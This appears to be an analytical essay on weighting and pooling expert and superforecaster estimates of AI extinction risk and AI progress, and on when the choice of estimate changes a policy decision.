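The evidence that performance weights improve forecasts has become stronger. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes early tests for judging the classical model by its own formula and on the same questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues avoided reusing questions by setting the weights on about 80% of each panel's test questions and checking them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels.

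However, the check used the model's own formula, and the questions came from the same exercise. Performance weights did better overall because they produced narrower ranges. On calibration alone, equal weights scored slightly better (0.54 against 0.43, where higher is better).

Much of the improvement in Cooke and colleagues' data came from pooling experts' full ranges instead of averaging their medians. With equal weights, pooling brought predictions 46% closer to the truth on the researchers' measure, and adding performance weights raised this to 65%. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that organisers should never average experts' single best guesses, because a few wildly wrong ones can dominate the result however many people take part. This advice is useful for questions about AI revenue or computing power, but it applies less directly to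 the chance of extinction, because a probability already expresses uncertainty about whether the event will happen.

Calleo's simulations suggest that performance weighting works best when it keeps every expert. The standard version excludes experts below a cut-off, which usually leaves one or two with nearly all the weight, and it gained little or nothing over equal weights on new questions. Weighting all the experts by their scores reduced the error by 13% to 19%. Calleo's correction for related questions did not improve these forecasts further, although it treated well-calibrated experts more fairly. In the simulations, a quarter to a half of the experts had built-in faults that the weighting could detect, and a panel of AI forecasters may not differ so clearly.

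Budescu and Chen instead measure whether the group's average forecast is better with a person than without them. Suppose three people give an event a 20% chance, a fourth gives it 60%, and it happens. The average of 30% has a Brier score of 0.49, where lower is better. Without the fourth person, the average would have been 20%, which scores 0.64, so that person contributed +0.15. Leaving out one of the others would have improved the score to 0.44, so each of them contributed about −0.05. The method drops everyone whose average contribution is negative and weights the rest by their average contribution.

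Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights on 1,233 volunteers and 104 events, calculating weights only for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. Contribution weights beat the simple average by 28%, while weights based on people's own past scores did worse than the simple average. They suggest this is because most people do well on the same questions and badly on the same questions, so raw scores hardly distinguish between them. They then used only past results to forecast 90 later events, and contribution weights beat the simple average on 71 of them. Contribution weights did worse on economic events, but there were only 16 of these.

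In the European inflation forecasts, the average of the six best contributors was more accurate than the average of all the positive contributors. With fewer than three people, the average was less accurate than the simple average of everyone. A government that wants to rely on proven forecasters should therefore consult several, not just the top one.

The main objection to using contribution weights for AI forecasts is that they reward correct dissent, and one dissenting belief can look like many when the questions are related. Femi, who expects AI to move fast and knows nothing else, would earn a large contribution score in a cautious crowd if AI moved fast that year. The weights would then work worst when progress slowed, because Femi's forecasts would still count for more.

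### Pooling 0.38% and 3%

The XPT's two medians for extinction from AI by 2100 show how much the choice of weights matters. The arithmetic mean is

(0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.69%

and the geometric mean is

√(0.38% × 3%) = 1.07%

The table adds the results of giving one group twice the weight of the other.

| Weights, superforecasters to AI experts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.25% | 0.76% |
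| 1 to 1 | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 1 to 2 | 2.13% | 1.51% |

Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean changes the equal-weight figure more than doubling either group's weight does. An analyst's choice of formula could therefore affect the estimate more than a minister's decision about which group to trust.

The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks one of the two figures is the true probability and assigns a chance to each. Even if the minister gives the experts' figure only a 10% chance of being right, the result is 0.64% (0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 3%), and nearly half of that comes from the experts' figure. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are trying to measure the same thing and tend to be wrong by a factor, such as three times too high or too low. It also gives very high estimates less influence. Nobody knows which description fits the XPT better.

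Weights estimated from a short record should move back towards equality, just as a winner's next score should move back towards the average. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses a simple mixture:

final weight = λ × estimated weight + (1 − λ) × equal weight

With λ = 1 the organiser relies entirely on the estimated weights, and with λ = 0 the track record has no effect. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes a related method from 1986, in which Clemen and Winkler keep the weights close to equal unless strong data support different ones.

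A reasonable value for λ is the reliability of the scores. For a different kind of question, we can multiply reliability by transfer, the correlation between the two skills. Suppose questions about world events gave superforecasters 80% of the weight. Without shrinkage, the arithmetic pool would be 0.90%. With a reliability of 0.3, the superforecasters' weight falls to

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

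and the pool rises to 1.45%. If transfer to extinction questions is also 0.3, λ is 0.09, the weight is 52.7% and the pool is 1.62%.

Suppose the organiser instead uses AI benchmark questions, which give the experts 80% of the weight. The pooled estimate is then 2.48% before shrinkage and 1.76% after it. Changing the test questions moves the estimate from 0.90% to 2.48% before shrinkage, but makes almost no difference after it. The values of 0.3 are only illustrative. No one has measured transfer to extinction questions, so it could be zero.

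Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' figures of 0.38% and 3%. Both could be too high, since people may be bad at distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million, or both could be too low. If the true risk were 0.01% or 10%, no weighted average of the two figures could match it.

### When the choice changes a decision

A policy that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L is worth its cost if

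p × r × L > C, that is, if p > C / (r × L)

where p is the probability of the loss. The right-hand side is the policy's threshold. Choosing between the superforecasters and the AI experts changes the decision only if the threshold is between 0.38% and 3%. With a threshold of 0.1%, both estimates justify the policy, and with one of 5%, neither does. At 1%, the superforecasters' figure counts against the policy and the experts' in favour. Five of the six pooled figures in the table are also above 1%, so most ways of combining the groups would lead to the same choice.

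Thresholds for extinction can be much lower than that. Suppose a US agency values each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, which makes L $3,400 trillion. If a $100 billion policy would remove a tenth of the risk, its threshold is about 0.03%, and even the superforecasters' estimate is more than ten times as high. The two estimates lead to different decisions only if the policy would remove between about 0.1% and 0.8% of the risk.

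An agency that accepts this calculation should spend less time deciding whose p to use and more time estimating r, the effect of the policy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI would make extinction more likely, r is negative for such restrictions, and no value of p can justify them. C must also include every cost of the policy, such as delayed medical advances.

The gap between the groups' estimates can matter more when a government sets a target. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger imagines an official who wants the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity to be below 5%. The official has to cut the risk by more than half if the experts' estimate of 12% is right, but the risk is already below the target if the superforecasters' estimate of about 2% is right.

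For less extreme disasters, it hardly matters which group policymakers rely on. The Forecasting Research Institute found median estimates of 62% and 70% for a major AI-caused disaster by 2050, and very few policies would be justified at one figure but not the other.

### What people in the field recommend

Karger advises publishing both groups' figures and running the analysis with each. If 0.3% and 3% lead to the same answer, the decision does not depend on which group one trusts. If the answer changes, the analyst should be less confident in the recommendation and tell the minister why. Rodriguez cites Matt Clancy's study of whether scientific research does more good than harm, where the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts Clancy used. Karger compares the project to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which shows how economists' expectations change over time. The weakness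 of Karger's advice is that a minister who gets two answers still has to choose between them.

Publishing both sets of estimates can also show which evidence would help resolve disagreements. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so a test of that ability would resolve much of the disagreement about speed.

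Experts and superforecasters disagreed about the danger, even when they assumed that AI progress would speed up threefold or tenfold. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for all of them. METR cautions that this was a small pilot study and that some participants may have understood the questions differently.

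Good Judgment recommends combining superforecasters with AI. It expects AI to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, but thinks people will still be needed where data are scarce and conditions are changing. People can also work out which questions are worth asking. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* describes this skill as essential, and no leaderboard measures it. The company sells forecasts to governments and is building its own AI tools, so it would profit if officials followed its recommendation. A fair test would compare the combination of superforecasters and AI with each alone, on the same questions and dates.

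Todd's results on recent AI progress favour AI experts instead, and he counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. A government could reasonably give such people extra weight on how soon AI will reach a particular ability, but METR's pilot shows that this would not settle the dispute about risk.

Others would choose policies that work whichever forecast is right. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts estimated the chance that a US government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Their central estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The report recommends policies that would prepare the country for either a government project or a purely private one.

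This approach suits measures that are cheap or useful anyway, such as better testing of AI systems. It helps less with expensive measures that make sense only if the risk is high. It still requires some forecasting, because a government cannot prepare for everything and has to judge which possibilities are likely enough to include.

### Official use and forecasting for effect

One documented link between these forecasts and government in 2025 and 2026 is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about growth and employment. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where Karger works, published it as a working paper, with a notice that its views are not necessarily the Federal Reserve's. The researchers also thank people who attended a seminar at the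 Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress. Officials have therefore discussed such forecasts, but this is not evidence that they have based a decision on them.

The study's results suggest that which group's forecasts policymakers use matters less for the economy than for extinction. Karger and colleagues found that differences between the groups' economic forecasts were small compared with the disagreement within each group. When asked about policies, however, economists and the public wanted different ones. Only 13.7% of economists supported a job guarantee, for instance, while the public supported broad measures of this kind as well as targeted ones such as retraining.

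If officials began to act on forecasts, forecasters would have a reason to misreport them. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz on this danger. Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk is 1% and wants a policy that officials would adopt only if the risk were at least 1.5%. Reporting 2% might trigger the policy. Even if someone could score the forecast, the exaggeration would worsen the expected Brier score by only (0.02 − 0.01)², or 0.0001. A forecaster who opposed the policy could understate the risk for a similarly small penalty, and both could keep excellent records by answering every short-run question honestly.

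Experts already face such pressures. Leech and Yagudin point out that a department that funds science may want to present its own bets favorably, and they see forecasters' independence as an advantage. But a forecaster whose income or access depends on a ministry would lose some of that independence.

The method of combining forecasts affects how far one person can move the pooled estimate by exaggerating. If one of 29 experts raises an estimate from 3% to 50%, the arithmetic mean rises by 1.6 percentage points, while the median moves at most to the next person's answer. If a performance-weighted scheme gave that expert 98.2% of the weight, as in the study of political violence, the pooled estimate would rise by 46 points. Concentrating weight on the best forecasters therefore gives them more influence and more reason to misuse it. In the slides *Contribution weighted model*, Chen describes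 contribution weighting as robust to dishonest forecasters, but the method can detect dishonesty only on questions that resolve.

Prediction markets have some protection against manipulation, because anyone who pushes a price away from the truth lets other traders profit by pushing it back. Leech and Yagudin add that this works only if the market is large compared with what the manipulator is willing to lose. It would also work poorly for a question about human extinction by 2100, since traders who bet against a false price would have to wait decades for their money, and nobody could collect on a bet that extinction would happen.

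An honest forecast can turn out wrong because it influences policy. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident next year is 20% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts, and the government will act on any forecast above 10%. A forecast of 20% leads the government to act, which lowers the chance to 5%, while a forecast of 5% leads it to do nothing, which leaves the chance at 20%. Neither forecast can be accurate, and the forecaster who gave the useful warning will probably get the worse score.

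Officials can reduce this problem by asking for two forecasts, one for each choice the government might make. Organisers can later score the forecast for the choice the government made, so a forecaster whose warning prevented an accident no longer gets a worse score because of it. The forecast for the other choice can never be scored, so anyone who wants to influence the decision can still exaggerate that one.
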